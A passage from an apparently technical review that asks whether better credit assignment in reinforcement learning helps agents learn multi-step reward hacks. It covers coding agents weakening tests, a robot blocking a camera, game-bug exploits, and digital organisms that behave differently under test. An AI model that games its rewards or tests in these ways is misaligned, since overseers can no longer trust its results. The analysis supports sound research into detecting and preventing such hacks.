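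The rates come from a model and a set of artificial tasks from 2024, but later work has also found that exploits spread, including EleutherAI's experiments with held-out coding exploits. Wong and colleagues cite a 2025 Anthropic study, *Natural emergent misalignment from reward hacking in production RL*, in which models that learned to hack their training tasks became misaligned more broadly. They note that Anthropic first had to prime its models to hack, whereas their own three environments produced hacking without special prompts or fine-tuning. Even if a designer removes every reward for partial progress within a task, the agent may therefore have learned the first steps of an exploit elsewhere.

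## Better credit assignment and faster learning of exploits

Partial credit adds rewards along the way, but other methods leave the final reward unchanged and try to identify which actions earned it. If a coding agent passes because it weakened a test, such a method would give nearly all the credit to the turn where it did so, whereas basic GRPO would credit every turn equally.

Researchers develop better credit assignment methods so that agents can learn long tasks from fewer episodes. But measured reward doesn't separate useful preparation, such as fetching the trolley, from the setup for an exploit, such as blocking the camera. A method that finds useful preparation sooner should therefore also find exploit setups sooner.

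### Redistributing the return

Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced RUDDER in 2018. Ramesh, He and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reward-Based Hindsight Credit Assignment*, describe it as a method that learns to predict the return and uses the predictions to reshape the rewards of past episodes. The basic procedure has three steps:

1. Train a network to predict an episode's total reward from the states and actions so far.
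2. After an episode, calculate the prediction at every step.
3. Replace each step's reward with the change in the prediction.

Suppose the two-box robot blocks the camera half the time and then continues with probability 0.9 at each step. An accurate predictor would redistribute the rewards of a completed exploit as follows.

| Action | Original reward | Predicted total afterwards | Redistributed reward |
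|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 1.233 | – |
| Block | 0 | 1.466 | 0.233 |
| Continue (step 2) | 0 | 1.629 | 0.163 |
| Continue (step 3) | 1 | 1.810 | 0.181 |
| Continue (step 4) | 0 | 1.900 | 0.090 |
| Continue (step 5) | 1 | 2.000 | 0.100 |

Delivering the box lowers the prediction from 1.233 to 1, so its redistributed reward is −0.233. With an accurate predictor, this redistribution is potential-based shaping, so it doesn't change the best policy. But even a one-step learner would now block the camera. The method works only after the predictor has been trained on enough completed exploits to learn that a blocked camera leads to reward.

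### Crediting actions in hindsight

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed in 2019, compares the probability that the agent would take an action with the probability that it took that action once the outcome is known. If the second probability is higher, the action gets more credit.

In the version Ramesh and colleagues use, the outcome is a later reward. Let hₖ(a | s, r) be the probability that the agent took action a in state s, given that it received reward r after k more steps. Then

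q(s, a) = E[Σₖ γᵏ × hₖ(a | s, rₜ₊ₖ) / π(a | s) × rₜ₊ₖ].

The proof uses Bayes' rule, by which the chance of a reward after an action is

P(r | s, a) = P(a | s, r) × P(r | s) / P(a | s).

Multiplying by r and summing over all rewards and delays gives the formula. The average is over all episodes from state s, so an episode can provide information about actions the agent didn't take.

In the two-box example, suppose the robot first switches on a red or a blue light. Neither light has any effect. The robot makes every choice with even odds. In one episode, it switches on the red light, blocks the camera and completes the exploit.

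- **The light.** Half of all episodes with a reward at step 3 had a red light, so the ratio is 0.5/0.5 = 1 for red and also for blue. The same is true at step 5. Both colours get a credit of 2, and the update favours neither.
- **The camera.** Only a robot that blocked the camera can earn a reward at step 3 or 5, so the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2 for blocking and 0 for delivering. Blocking gets 2 + 2 = 4, and delivering gets 0.

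The credit of 4 is higher than the 2 the exploit earns because it balances the half of episodes in which the robot doesn't block the camera. The average over all episodes is 0.5 × (2/4 + 2/16) ≈ 0.31, the value of blocking calculated earlier. REINFORCE would raise the parameters for blocking and for the red light by 1 each, before multiplying by the learning rate. With an accurate hindsight model, the hindsight update also raises the parameter for blocking by 1 but leaves the light's parameter unchanged, so it isolates the setup from a single episode.

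The original method conditions on later states instead of rewards. If the light stays on, every later state shows that it was red, so the hindsight probability of red is 1, and the red light gets as much credit as under REINFORCE. Meulemans and colleagues identified this problem in 2023 and proposed Counterfactual Contribution Analysis (COCOA), which can condition on rewards.

COCOA still uses REINFORCE for the reward that arrives immediately after an action. Ramesh and colleagues show that this adds a lot of noise when immediate rewards are random, and their method, R-HCA, uses the hindsight ratio for those rewards too. They tested it on a task in which only the first action matters, because it decides whether the final reward is 0.02 or −0.02. Each of the 50 steps before the final reward adds a random −0.08 or 0.12. By the earlier formula for noise from other steps, a learner that only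 compared returns would need about 2,500 episodes of each kind to detect the first action's effect. R-HCA learned the right first action fastest, and COCOA also beat methods that use a learned value function.

In another task, an agent moved a paddle to catch a falling fruit about 40 steps later, but only its first four moves counted. With large random rewards along the way, a method using a critic and λ = 0.8 failed almost completely, while R-HCA did well. With smaller random rewards, the critic method did better at nearly every delay. On a simulated moon landing with frequent informative rewards, the hindsight methods were far behind. Their advantage was greatest when an early action mattered and much of what followed was noise, conditions that also make a distant setup hard to credit.

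Hindsight models also need updating as the policy changes. If the robot starts blocking the camera more often, the probability that it blocked the camera, given that it got a reward, can change too. Ramesh and colleagues therefore train their hindsight models on recent episodes and can't easily reuse old episodes.

### Restarting from a saved state

A more direct method is to return to a decision, called a reset, then try something else and compare the results. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (Samanta, Magesh and colleagues, 2026) applies resets to language models that solve problems in several steps. VinePPO, a method from 2024, runs several continuations from the points before and after a step and credits the step with the difference in average reward.

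Luck still affects these comparisons. Suppose a coding agent passes 90% of the time after weakening a test and 20% of the time otherwise. If the training system finishes one attempt from each branch, the branch with the weakened test does better in 72% of comparisons, ties in 26% and does worse in 2%. Suppose the agent has already weakened the test, and the system compares reading an irrelevant file with not reading it. Both branches pass 90% of the time, but their results still differ in 18% of comparisons by chance. Li, Lee and Bareinboim (2026), in *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment*, argue that existing credit methods often fail to separate an agent's skill from such luck.

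In *Same Luck, Different Choice*, Surio, Engel and colleagues (2026) remove much of the noise in comparing two branches by reusing the random numbers that help determine each word fragment the language model chooses. Their method, TWICE, labels these numbers by turn, line and position, so that later turns in both branches use the same ones even if the first changed turn has a different length. When the tools are deterministic and a decision has no effect on what follows, the two branches give the same result and the decision gets zero credit.

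With p = 0.9 and 100 irrelevant random steps, a learner needed about 920 episodes of each kind to distinguish blocking the camera from delivering. Restarting with independent random numbers doesn't help much, because the noise comes after the decision. If shared random numbers cancel the noise from all the irrelevant steps, only the variation in the exploit itself remains. Its variance is about 0.63 and the difference in value is 0.47, so about 4 × 0.63/0.47² ≈ 12 pairs of episodes are enough.

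Surio and colleagues trained agents to answer questions using a search tool. TWICE gave credit with the wrong sign in 6.9% of cases, compared with 21.7% when the branches had independent randomness. A three-billion-parameter model trained with TWICE averaged 42.7% on seven benchmarks, compared with 37.4% with GRPO. TWICE generated 1.7 times as many tokens as GRPO, but doubling GRPO's tokens raised its average only to 38.1%, so the extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain.

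In *Learning Which Evidence-Seeking Decisions Matter*, Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation by replaying only some decisions. A predictor gives every decision a provisional credit d. The training system replays each decision with probability q. When it replays one, it measures the difference D between the two branches and changes the credit to d + (D − d)/q. If d is 0.2, q is 0.25 and the replay gives a difference of 1, the credit becomes 0.2 + 0.8/0.25 = 3.4. The other three-quarters of the time it stays at 0.2, so the average is 1, the same as if the system replayed every decision.

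### Step-level credit for language-model agents

Restarts require an environment that the training system can save and restore. Several methods for language-model agents avoid this requirement by using information from finished episodes.

Tan and colleagues adapted hindsight credit to language models in a method called HCAPO. Instead of training a separate hindsight model, they use the agent's own model:

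1. After an episode, add the successful outcome to the prompt and calculate how likely the model finds each action it took.
2. Divide each action's score by the average score in the episode, and limit the ratio to a fixed range.
3. Multiply the ratio by the discounted final reward.
4. Compare the results within the group of attempts, and add this comparison to the ordinary GRPO advantage.

An action that scores twice the average gets a ratio of 2, if that is within the limits. In successful episodes, Tan and colleagues remove negative hindsight adjustments, so the method can increase an action's credit but not reduce it. With a seven-billion-parameter model, HCAPO raised the success rate from GRPO's 77.6% to 91.4% on ALFWorld, a text game of household tasks, and from 66.1% to 73.8% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. Spreading credit across neighbouring steps raised the ALFWorld result to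 96.9%.

For an exploit, the ratio depends on whether the model connects the setup with success. A model that knows weak tests are easy to pass may assign a higher probability to weakening a test once its prompt includes a passing result, and HCAPO would then amplify the credit for that turn. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* gives a reason to doubt such scores. In its experiment, a model rescored fixed reasoning traces after being told that the answer was correct, and again after being told that it was wrong. The scores of most affected tokens moved in the same direction both times, and the largest changes were often in interchangeable wording. The experiment covered tokens in long reasoning, so whole turns may behave differently.

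*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes GACA, which combines GRPO's advantage for the whole episode with a step-level advantage from an earlier method, GiGPO. GiGPO finds steps in different attempts where the agents saw the same thing and compares the returns that followed. GACA divides how surprising each response was to the model by the average for that episode. If this ratio is c, the step-level advantage gets a weight of 0.5 + 0.25c, capped at 1, and the episode-level advantage gets the rest.

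If weakening a test is twice as surprising as an average turn, its credit comes entirely from the comparison with other attempts at the same point. If reading a file is half as surprising as average, the comparison gets a weight of 0.625. A rare setup action may therefore get more precise credit when the agent first tries it. But *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* warns that a comparison with few attempts can mislead. Rare actions that happened to precede success can get advantages that are much too large.

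With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GACA succeeded on 96.9% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mixture of the two credits. Shuffling the surprise scores among the steps lowered success to 88.5%, so it mattered which steps got the more precise credit. On WebShop, GACA reached 81.0% with the small model and 83.6% with a seven-billion-parameter model. GRPO reached 56.8% and 66.1%, but those figures come from another paper, and GACA's come from the best checkpoint of a single training run, at least on ALFWorld.

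In Self-Credit, a method from Yin and colleagues, the agent periodically summarizes its work and cites the turns that mattered. The training system then looks for matching turns in other attempts. A cited turn gets the largest boost if at least two successful attempts cite it and no failed attempt does. It gets no boost if both successful and failed attempts cite it. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of difficult searches, Self-Credit beat the strongest other training method by 8.5 percentage points with an eight-billion-parameter model and by 5.6 with a larger one.

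This rule would favor an effective exploit. If several attempts pass by weakening the same test and cite the turn where they weakened it, while the failed attempts left the test alone, the rule gives that setup turn the largest boost it allows.

### What episode logs can't identify

Methods that use only finished episodes have a limit that more data can't remove. Zhang proves that a log of text, actions and rewards may not even reveal whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose a log shows that a coding agent always passes, and that it weakens a test in half of its attempts. At least two explanations fit:

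- In half of the repositories, the original test is broken and no honest program can pass. The agent weakens tests only there. Weakening a test in every repository would raise the pass rate from 50% to 100%.
- Half of the repositories have a hidden check that fails any program whose tests have changed. The agent leaves the tests alone there and weakens them elsewhere, although it would have passed anyway. Weakening a test in every repository would lower the pass rate from 100% to 50%.

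If the log contains no sign of the broken test or the hidden check, the two cases look identical, even though the effect of weakening a test is +0.5 in one and −0.5 in the other.

Trying both actions from the same state shows how their outcomes differ there, as long as the training system restores everything that affects the outcome. Giving the model the same conversation again isn't enough if files, caches or a server have changed. Of the 42 papers that Zhang examined in full, 19 proposed methods that explicitly deal with limits on replay. Zhang treats scores from critics, judges and the model itself as predictions until someone checks them against real continuations.

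When the effects of an exploit's setup don't appear in the conversation, log-based methods may be slow to credit the setup or may credit the wrong action. A method that restores the full environment would find the setup either way.

### Faster learning without a new objective

A method that only reduces noise leaves the average update unchanged. Meng and colleagues show that when credit comes from a comparison with an alternative, this requires that the choice of alternative not depend on the action the agent took, though it may depend on what happened before the decision. Otherwise, the comparison can favour the wrong action. For an untrained two-box robot, blocking is worth 0.31 and delivering is worth 1. If the training system compared blocking with doing nothing and delivering with the completed exploit, blocking would get +0.31 and delivering −1.

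With a valid comparison, better credit assignment at first discourages the untrained robot from blocking. But it also brings training closer to the exact expected gradient, which led to the exploit in the earlier calculation. A noisy run could settle on delivery before reaching the exploit. So a method can make training more likely to reach the exploit even if it doesn't change which policy is best.

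An agent with better credit assignment still has to explore, although restarts may help by letting it try alternatives it passed over. After its first successes, more precise credit should reduce the number of successes it needs to learn a multi-step exploit.

### Methods that change what training rewards

Other methods alter the learning signal, and some introduce a judge that the agent can influence.

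| Method | What determines the credit | Effect on the best policy | What the agent can exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| VinePPO and TWICE restarts | Measured reward in new continuations | None, if the credit is used alone | The measured reward |
| R-HCA | A model of which actions precede each reward | None, if the model is accurate | The measured reward |
| GACA | Comparisons weighted by surprise | Possible change | The measured reward and errors in the comparisons |
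| HCAPO | The agent's own model | Possible change | The measured reward and the model's scores |
| Self-Credit | Turns that the agent cites | Possible change | The measured reward and the citations |
| EFCA | Phrases in messages from the environment | Possible change | The measured reward and the messages |

EFCA, a method from Huo and colleagues, multiplies each step's return by a weight. In ALFWorld, the message "Nothing happens" lowers the weight, and messages such as "You open" raise it. If the weights are 0.8 and 1.2, an action that leads to success 70% of the time and produces a positive message gets an average weighted return of 0.84, while one that always leads to success but produces a negative message gets 0.8. In a coding task, a rule that counted "file saved" as progress would give extra credit for weakening a test whenever the attempt passed.

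Yin and colleagues warn that an agent trained on its own citations could learn to cite every turn. Comparing attempts limits this, because a turn that also appears in failed attempts loses its extra credit. But the comparison relies on the final reward being correct, so it can't detect a turn that succeeds by cheating.

Changing the objective can also reduce hacking. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) attributes such a reduction to PURE's lowest-score rule, which makes one kind of exploit less rewarding but doesn't assign credit for the original reward more accurately.

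### Honest skills, audits and unsupported claims

One reply is that better credit assignment also helps agents learn honest skills faster, which reduces the benefit of cheating under a pass-or-fail reward. If an agent's chance of passing honestly rises from 20% to 80%, an exploit that works 90% of the time improves its chances by only 10 percentage points instead of 70. Better credit assignment could therefore prevent an agent from adopting an exploit if the agent becomes competent at the task before it has tried the exploit often enough to learn it.

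The effect on this race probably depends on how long each strategy is. Meng and colleagues compared their method with one that replayed just as much but used the results less carefully. On a benchmark of questions that require linked facts, their method's advantage was 3.1 percentage points with two links, 4.5 with three and 4.7 with four. It was 4.4 points when only one chain of evidence led to the answer, and 1.7 when more than one did. These differences are uncertain, but they suggest that precise credit helps most when several steps are all necessary, as in both setup-then-exploit strategies and long honest repairs. It would help least with single-action exploits, which need no credit across steps, so honest work could become more competitive with them.

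Precise credit could also help an auditor find the setup. In one of Meng and colleagues' tests, the 1% of decisions with the most weight carried about 26% of the update's total weight. An auditor could start with those decisions, although some of the largest weights came from noisy corrections to decisions that the system rarely replayed.

An auditor can't distinguish blocking the camera from fetching a trolley by high credit alone, but can score the same two branches again with a stricter measure of success. Compared with delivery, the completed two-box exploit earns 1 more in measured reward but 1 less under Farquhar and colleagues' ideal reward. A decision that raises measured reward but lowers the stricter score is likely a setup for an exploit. The auditor needs a stricter measure that the exploit doesn't also defeat, but has to apply it to only a few decisions.

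Some evidence suggests that better credit assignment can improve behaviour directly. Meng and colleagues trained agents with and without replay-based credit, and with and without penalties for making unsupported claims and trying to read the evaluator's data.

| Replay-based credit | Penalties | Correct answers with complete evidence | Unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 30.14% | 17.30% |
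| Yes | No | 36.15% | 14.05% |
| No | Yes | 31.03% | 9.59% |
| Yes | Yes | 36.82% | 6.28% |

Better credit reduced unsupported claims by about 3.3 percentage points on average, and the penalties reduced them by about 7.7. An unsupported claim isn't necessarily a reward hack, though. The final reward also required complete evidence, so an agent couldn't earn it with a lucky guess. So better credit helped when the reward was already close to the intended outcome. Corrupting 20% of the verifier's labels during training lowered the share of fully correct answers from 36.8% to 30.2%, about the same as for the less careful method.

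### An experiment that would separate the effects

Farquhar and colleagues kept an exploitable reward fixed and compared full backward credit with none. They didn't test whether an agent that already gets backward credit learns exploits faster when that credit becomes more precise. The gains reported for HCAPO, GACA and TWICE are on intended tasks, so they don't show whether this happens.

A direct test needs an environment with separate measured and true rewards. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa and Khan, 2026) provides one for arithmetic problems, where the measured reward is whether tests pass and the true reward is whether the mathematics is correct. Testing credit assignment across steps would require a version in which the agent changes the tests in one turn and benefits several turns later. That version would also need an honest strategy of similar length that includes its own unrewarded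 preparation.

The researcher would train three copies of the same model, one with whole-episode credit, one with restart-based credit, and one with restart-based credit shuffled among the turns. The shuffled version would control for the size of the updates. All three would need the same reward, total computation and initial rate of hacking. Khalifa and Khan found that models can learn to hack when as little as 1% of their fine-tuning examples contain hacks, so the researcher could set the initial rate by including hacks in the fine-tuning data.

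The test would mainly measure how many episodes the agent takes to learn each strategy and how often it uses each at the end. It would need many runs per method, because the point at which hacking began varied widely between identical runs in Deng and colleagues' experiments. If precise credit sped up both strategies equally, that would support the simplest version of the argument that it helps agents learn both honest work and exploits. If it mainly sped up honest work, developers could use it to keep agents from settling on exploits. If it mainly sped up the exploit, developers would need to fix the reward before improving credit assignment.

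## Exploits of simulator and game bugs found by evolution and reinforcement learning

The methods described so far assign credit to actions within an episode. An evolutionary algorithm instead creates many slightly different agents, has each play a complete episode, and builds the next generation from those with the highest total scores, without working out which actions earned them. A setup action survives because agents that inherit the exploit also inherit the setup.

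### Selection on the total score

Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained agents to play Atari games with a simple algorithm of this kind, called a canonical evolution strategy. A neural network with about 1.7 million parameters θ chose the moves. Each round of training had four steps:

1. Make 798 copies of the network and add random noise to the parameters of each.
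2. Let each copy play one episode, always taking the action its network scores highest.
3. Rank the copies by their final game scores and keep the noise from the best 50.
4. Add a weighted average of that noise to θ.

The copy ranked i-th gets a weight proportional to log(50.5) − log(i), so the best copy gets about 8% of the total weight and the 50th about 0.02%. The weights depend only on rank, so a copy that comes first with a score of a million gets the same weight as one that comes first narrowly.

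In the two-box example, suppose each of 798 robots has a fixed choice for every step, drawn at random with even odds. About 25 robots complete the exploit and score 2. About 399 deliver honestly and score 1, about 75 block the camera but stop after the first box and also score 1, and the rest score 0. The best 50 are the 25 exploiters and 25 of the robots that scored 1, about four of which blocked the camera. So about 58% of the selected robots block the camera, compared with 50% of the population.

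REINFORCE makes blocking less likely from the same starting odds, because it counts every failed attempt and the average reward for blocking is only 0.31. Selection discards the failures. Descendants of the selected robots inherit the choice to continue, so they are more reliable at the later steps. Selection's advantage depends on a population large enough to include an exploiter, and a group of 16 robots would have none about 60% of the time.

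### Cost compared with policy gradients

A policy gradient varies the actions, whereas an evolution strategy varies the parameters once, before the episode begins. If ε is the random noise, σ its size and F the total score, then

∇E[F(θ + σε)] = E[F(θ + σε) ε/σ].

This is the REINFORCE formula with the randomness in the parameters instead of the actions. It describes an earlier evolution strategy from OpenAI, which Chrabaszcz and colleagues compared with their own.

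*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) explains that policy gradients get noisier as episodes get longer, but the term ε/σ in evolution strategies doesn't depend on episode length. Evolution strategies are therefore attractive when episodes are long, actions have lasting effects and no good value function is available. Those conditions also make it hard for gradient methods to credit a setup for a much later payoff.

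However, evolution learns very little from each episode. An episode of up to 25,000 steps produces one score, and each update moves 1.7 million parameters along a combination of only 50 random directions. A policy gradient, by contrast, calculates how each parameter affected each action. Chrabaszcz and colleagues had time for at most a few thousand updates per run, and even 1,000 updates require about 800,000 episodes.

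Evolution can also miss a useful setup. In the submarine game Seaquest, most runs settled on diving to the bottom and shooting left and right until the oxygen ran out. Selection on the total score usually failed to produce surfacing for air, which earns nothing immediately but lets the agent keep scoring.

### Three games compared

Two well-known reinforcement-learning cases used PPO, a policy-gradient method, instead. Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, trained an agent on an Atari game by starting it near the end of a recorded human game. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The table lists these with the two exploits that Chrabaszcz and colleagues found.

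| Case | Training | Score gained | From setup to payoff | What carried the credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q*bert, luring an enemy | Evolution strategy, 400 CPUs for 10 hours per run | No separate figure | A jump at the right moment, repeated | Selection on total score |
| Q*bert, blinking platforms | The same | Nearly 1 million points in successful episodes | Possibly the whole first level | Selection on total score |
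| Montezuma's Revenge, reappearing key | PPO, 128 GPUs for two weeks, about 50 billion frames | 74,500 points in total, against 71,500 in the demonstration | No figure reported | Returns and a value function, with a starting point that moved backward |
| Hide-and-seek, riding on a box | PPO, 380 million episodes before the strategy appeared | Up to 2 extra points for each step with a hider in view | Less than 144 steps | Mainly a value function |

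### Two evolved exploits in an Atari game

In Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of cubes, changing their colours while avoiding enemies. One evolved agent collected some points and then stopped trying to finish the level. It waited until an enemy was next to it, then jumped off the pyramid. The enemy followed and died. According to Chrabaszcz and colleagues, the agent lost a life, but the points for the enemy were enough to earn a new one, so the agent could repeat the trick.

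Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) say instead, in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, that the game doesn't count the death as a lost life. A player who already knew the trick gives the same account in a forum thread started by mckafka99 (2018). The agent sacrifices something for later points only if the death counts as a lost life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues let episodes continue after a death so that agents could learn strategies spanning several lives. Ending the episode at the first lost life would have prevented the repeated cycle if the death counts as one, as they report, but not otherwise.

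In the second exploit, the agent finished the first level and then hopped around, apparently at random. The game didn't move on to the next level, but the platforms blinked and the score kept rising. Lehman and colleagues put the previous best score at around 24,000 and say the exploit requires finishing the level in a specific order. Finishing in another order also earns points, so only the reward that comes after the level favours this one.

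The trained network triggered the bug unreliably. It averaged 263,242 points over 30 test episodes, but 22 of them had low scores, so the other eight must have averaged close to a million. The other two training runs averaged 16,673 and 5,137 points. At an earlier checkpoint, after at most two hours of training, none of the three runs averaged more than 8,000.

Players on the forum disagree about what triggers the bug. One reported reproducing it on a real console by following the agent's pattern, pausing briefly when the level ended and then moving. Another triggered it by accident and linked it to moving the joystick during the end-of-level bonus, probably with a particular enemy on the board. If the pattern matters, this is a long setup-then-exploit strategy, but if only the timing at the end matters, it is closer to a single-action glitch available once the level is complete.

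### Starting episodes near the reward

To reach the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. Random play earns a reward only about once in half a million steps. Salimans and Chen avoided most of this random search with a backward curriculum. They recorded one human game and started the agent near the end of that game. When at least 20% of attempts matched or beat the human's score from that point on, they moved the starting point back a little, and they repeated this until the agent played from the beginning.

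They first tested the method on a combination lock with N steps and two actions per step, which takes about 2ᴺ attempts to open by random play from the beginning. Starting one step from the end, the agent needs about two attempts to find the right action. Once it has learned that action, it starts two steps from the end and again has only one new action to find.

For N = 20, that reduces the number of attempts from about a million to about 40, if one success is enough to learn each action. Those 40 attempts take at most 2 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 420 steps. Salimans and Chen describe the scaling as quadratic in N, while OpenAI's earlier post on the same work, *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration* (2018), describes it as linear. Both are right in this calculation, because the number of attempts grows in proportion to N and the number of steps in proportion to N².

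The method also reduces the number of steps over which credit must be assigned. At first, only a few steps separate the agent's actions from the reward. By the time the starting point moves back, the value function already predicts that reward from the later states, so a new action that leads to one of them gets credit immediately.

If the demonstration were the full two-box exploit, the robot would first practise dropping the second box, then the first, and finally blocking the camera. Suppose that by the time it practises blocking, it has learned to continue the exploit 95% of the time at each later step. Blocking is then worth 0.95² + 0.95⁴ ≈ 1.72, compared with 1 for delivery, so training reinforces blocking from the start. A demonstration of honest delivery would contain no blocked-camera states to practise from.

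An agent can still depart from its demonstration, because this method rewards the score instead of imitation. About nine minutes into its game, the Montezuma agent used a key that had reappeared to take a different route from the human's. OpenAI's *Learn RL policies on Atari by resetting from a demonstration* (2018), the notes published with the code, attributes the key's return to a flaw in the emulator, the program that imitates the Atari console. Salimans and Chen's later paper calls it a feature of the game that they hadn't known about, in which the key returns after enough time has passed. On that account, the agent waited for something the game allows, which is ordinary preparation, not a reward hack. Salimans and Chen attribute the 3,000 points it gained over the demonstration to collecting more diamonds, and don't say how many points the key was worth.

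The case is better evidence for the training method than for exploitation, and the method was fragile. OpenAI reported in its notes that some runs failed to learn the game and that the successful one had to be restarted from a checkpoint halfway through. Training backward also requires an environment that can start from any saved state, as Irpan (2018) points out when discussing a later system that used the method.

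### Box surfing in hide-and-seek

Baker and colleagues gave the seekers 1 point for each step in which they could see a hider and −1 otherwise, and gave the hiders the opposite. Each episode lasted 240 steps. For the first 96, the seekers couldn't move and neither team received any reward, so the hiders could prepare.

The hiders learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place. The seekers learned to climb in with ramps, so the hiders learned to lock the ramps at the edge of the play area. The researchers expected this to be the last stage, but eventually a seeker dragged a box to a locked ramp, climbed the ramp and stepped onto the box. It then grabbed the box beneath it and moved, carrying the box along, until it could jump into the shelter. This "box surfing" worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground.

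This is the clearest setup-then-exploit strategy of the four. Fetching the box earned nothing and didn't reveal the hiders. The flaw in the movement rules was useful only once the seeker was on top of a box. If surfing kept a hider in view for 50 steps that the seekers would otherwise have lost, it raised their return by 100.

Little of that reward could have reached the setup directly, so most of the credit had to come through the value function. Training used generalized advantage estimation with γ = 0.998 and λ = 0.95. If the seeker first saw a hider 50 steps after fetching the box, about 7% of an unexpected reward would reach the decision to fetch it. A hider's first preparatory action came at least 96 steps before any reward, so at most about 0.6% would reach it.

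A comparison by Baker and colleagues supports this explanation. They normally gave the value function the full state of the world during training, including objects the agents couldn't see. When they restricted it to what each agent could see, agents trained with the same computing budget never got past ramp use, two stages before box surfing. A restricted value function also gives noisier credit for short plans, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of long delays.

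Training scale and environment variety also mattered. Runs with small training batches never reached the ramp-locking stage. In environments without randomly placed walls, at most four of the six stages appeared, so agents did not learn box surfing. Competition probably helped by letting seekers practise part of the plan early, since they learned to climb ramps long before they needed one to get onto a box.

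Packt Hub lists other exploits from the project. Hiders used a flaw in the contact physics to remove ramps from the play area, a setup step whose reward came from ordinary hiding afterward. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle.

### Evolved exploits with and without a setup

Most of the many exploits in the collection by Lehman and colleagues don't depend on an earlier action. Identifying those that do requires checking whether the agent had to prepare and whether the preparation alone would have been enough.

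| Evolved agent | Preparation | What raised its score or survival | Kind of exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital organism | Stops copying itself during a test | Survives the test and copies itself faster afterwards | Multi-step |
| Robot arm with a disabled gripper | Uses the box to force its fingers open | Grips the box and moves it | Multi-step workaround |
| Soft robot | Has a body with very few cells | Sinks into the ground, and the simulator pushes it out | Setup in the body |
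| Program-repair candidate | None | Deletes the files containing the correct answers | Single-action, with a lasting effect |
| Five-in-a-row player | None | Makes a move so distant that opponents run out of memory | Single-action |
| Sorting program | None | Returns an empty list, which counts as sorted | Single-action |

The researcher Charles Ofria studied digital organisms, small programs that copied themselves. To stop them from evolving to copy faster, he tested each mutant separately and removed any that copied faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that stopped copying when given the test inputs. When he randomized the inputs, organisms evolved that only some of the time performed the tasks that sped up their copying. One that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. Failing to copy gained an organism nothing during the test, but allowed it to copy faster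 later.

The soft robot's body was the setup for its exploit. The simulator took larger time steps for bodies with fewer cells, which let the robot sink into the ground before the simulator detected contact, and the resulting push moved it forward. Evolution can select a body and its movements together, but a method that credits only actions within an episode cannot learn a setup that exists before the first action.

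In the program-repair case, once one candidate had deleted the answer files, the grader gave perfect scores to the other candidates too. Selection on the total score could then no longer favour the program that had deleted them.

A change that eventually proves useful can also be harmful at first. Richard Lenski and others evolved digital organisms that could tell whether two numbers were equal. In two cases, a mutation on the way to this ability halved the organism's fitness, yet a later mutation built on it. Selection could not favor the harmful mutation for a benefit that had not yet appeared, so the lineage had to survive by chance until the later mutation occurred. When a setup and its payoff fall within one episode, by contrast, selection acts on their combined result.

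### Why catalogues can't give rates

Most of these cases come from the 1990s to 2019 and involve agents that learned without pretraining on human text. They show that exploits with a setup can arise under very different training methods, but not how often this happens. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for stories of surprises, received 90 submissions and selected 32 for a "greatest hits" collection. Even the 90 were a selected sample, because researchers had to notice a surprise and decide to report it.

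A catalogue of exploits may leave out many of the less conspicuous ones, because an agent that sets up a small, plausible increase in its score is harder to notice on video than a robot that somersaults instead of jumping. It also leaves out training runs in which nothing surprising happened. OpenAI says in its post on hide-and-seek that agents exploit their environments "quite often", but gives no count.

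Estimating how often runs find an exploit requires the total number of comparable runs as well as the number that found one. Both numbers are available for the blinking-platform bug, but the sample is small. One of three runs with the canonical evolution strategy reached scores near a million, and none of three runs with OpenAI's version did.

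## Planners that exploit errors in a learned world model

Evolved agents exploited bugs in simulators and games that people wrote, but an agent can also learn a simulator from data. This learned simulator, called a world model, predicts what the environment will do next, so the agent can try out actions in the model before taking them. The agent can then find an exploit without first carrying it out in the environment, and some of the exploits it finds work only in the model.

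### Scoring imagined plans

A planner begins with the current state and a candidate sequence of actions. The world model predicts the state and reward after the first action, then uses its own predicted state as the starting point for the second, and so on. The plan's score is its predicted return over a planning horizon of H steps. The planner compares many plans, carries out the first action or first few of the highest-scoring one, observes the result and plans again. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (Agrawal, Kalra et al., 2025) describes a common variant that scores a plan by how close its predicted final state is to a goal.

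When there are too many plans to score all of them, planners often use the cross-entropy method. It samples random plans, keeps the best ones, samples new plans similar to them, and repeats.

A planner scores the whole plan, so an early action gets credit for the reward it leads to later. A robot that chooses actions at random completes the two-box exploit once in 32 episodes on average, while a planner with an accurate model and a five-step horizon completes it on the first attempt. The model has to predict what blocks a camera's view and what happens when the camera detects nothing, but it can learn these two facts from separate episodes.

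Other agents use the model to train a policy on imagined episodes. Credit assignment then works as it does in ordinary reinforcement learning, except that the trial and error happens inside the model.

### Exploits that exist only in the model

Suppose the two-box robot's model predicts that once a box is in the far corner of the room, every further push will drop a box down the hole, when in reality nothing falls.

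| Plan | Predicted reward | Measured reward | Ideal reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver one box | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Block the camera and drop both boxes | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Push a box into the corner, then push it three more times | 3 | 0 | 0 |

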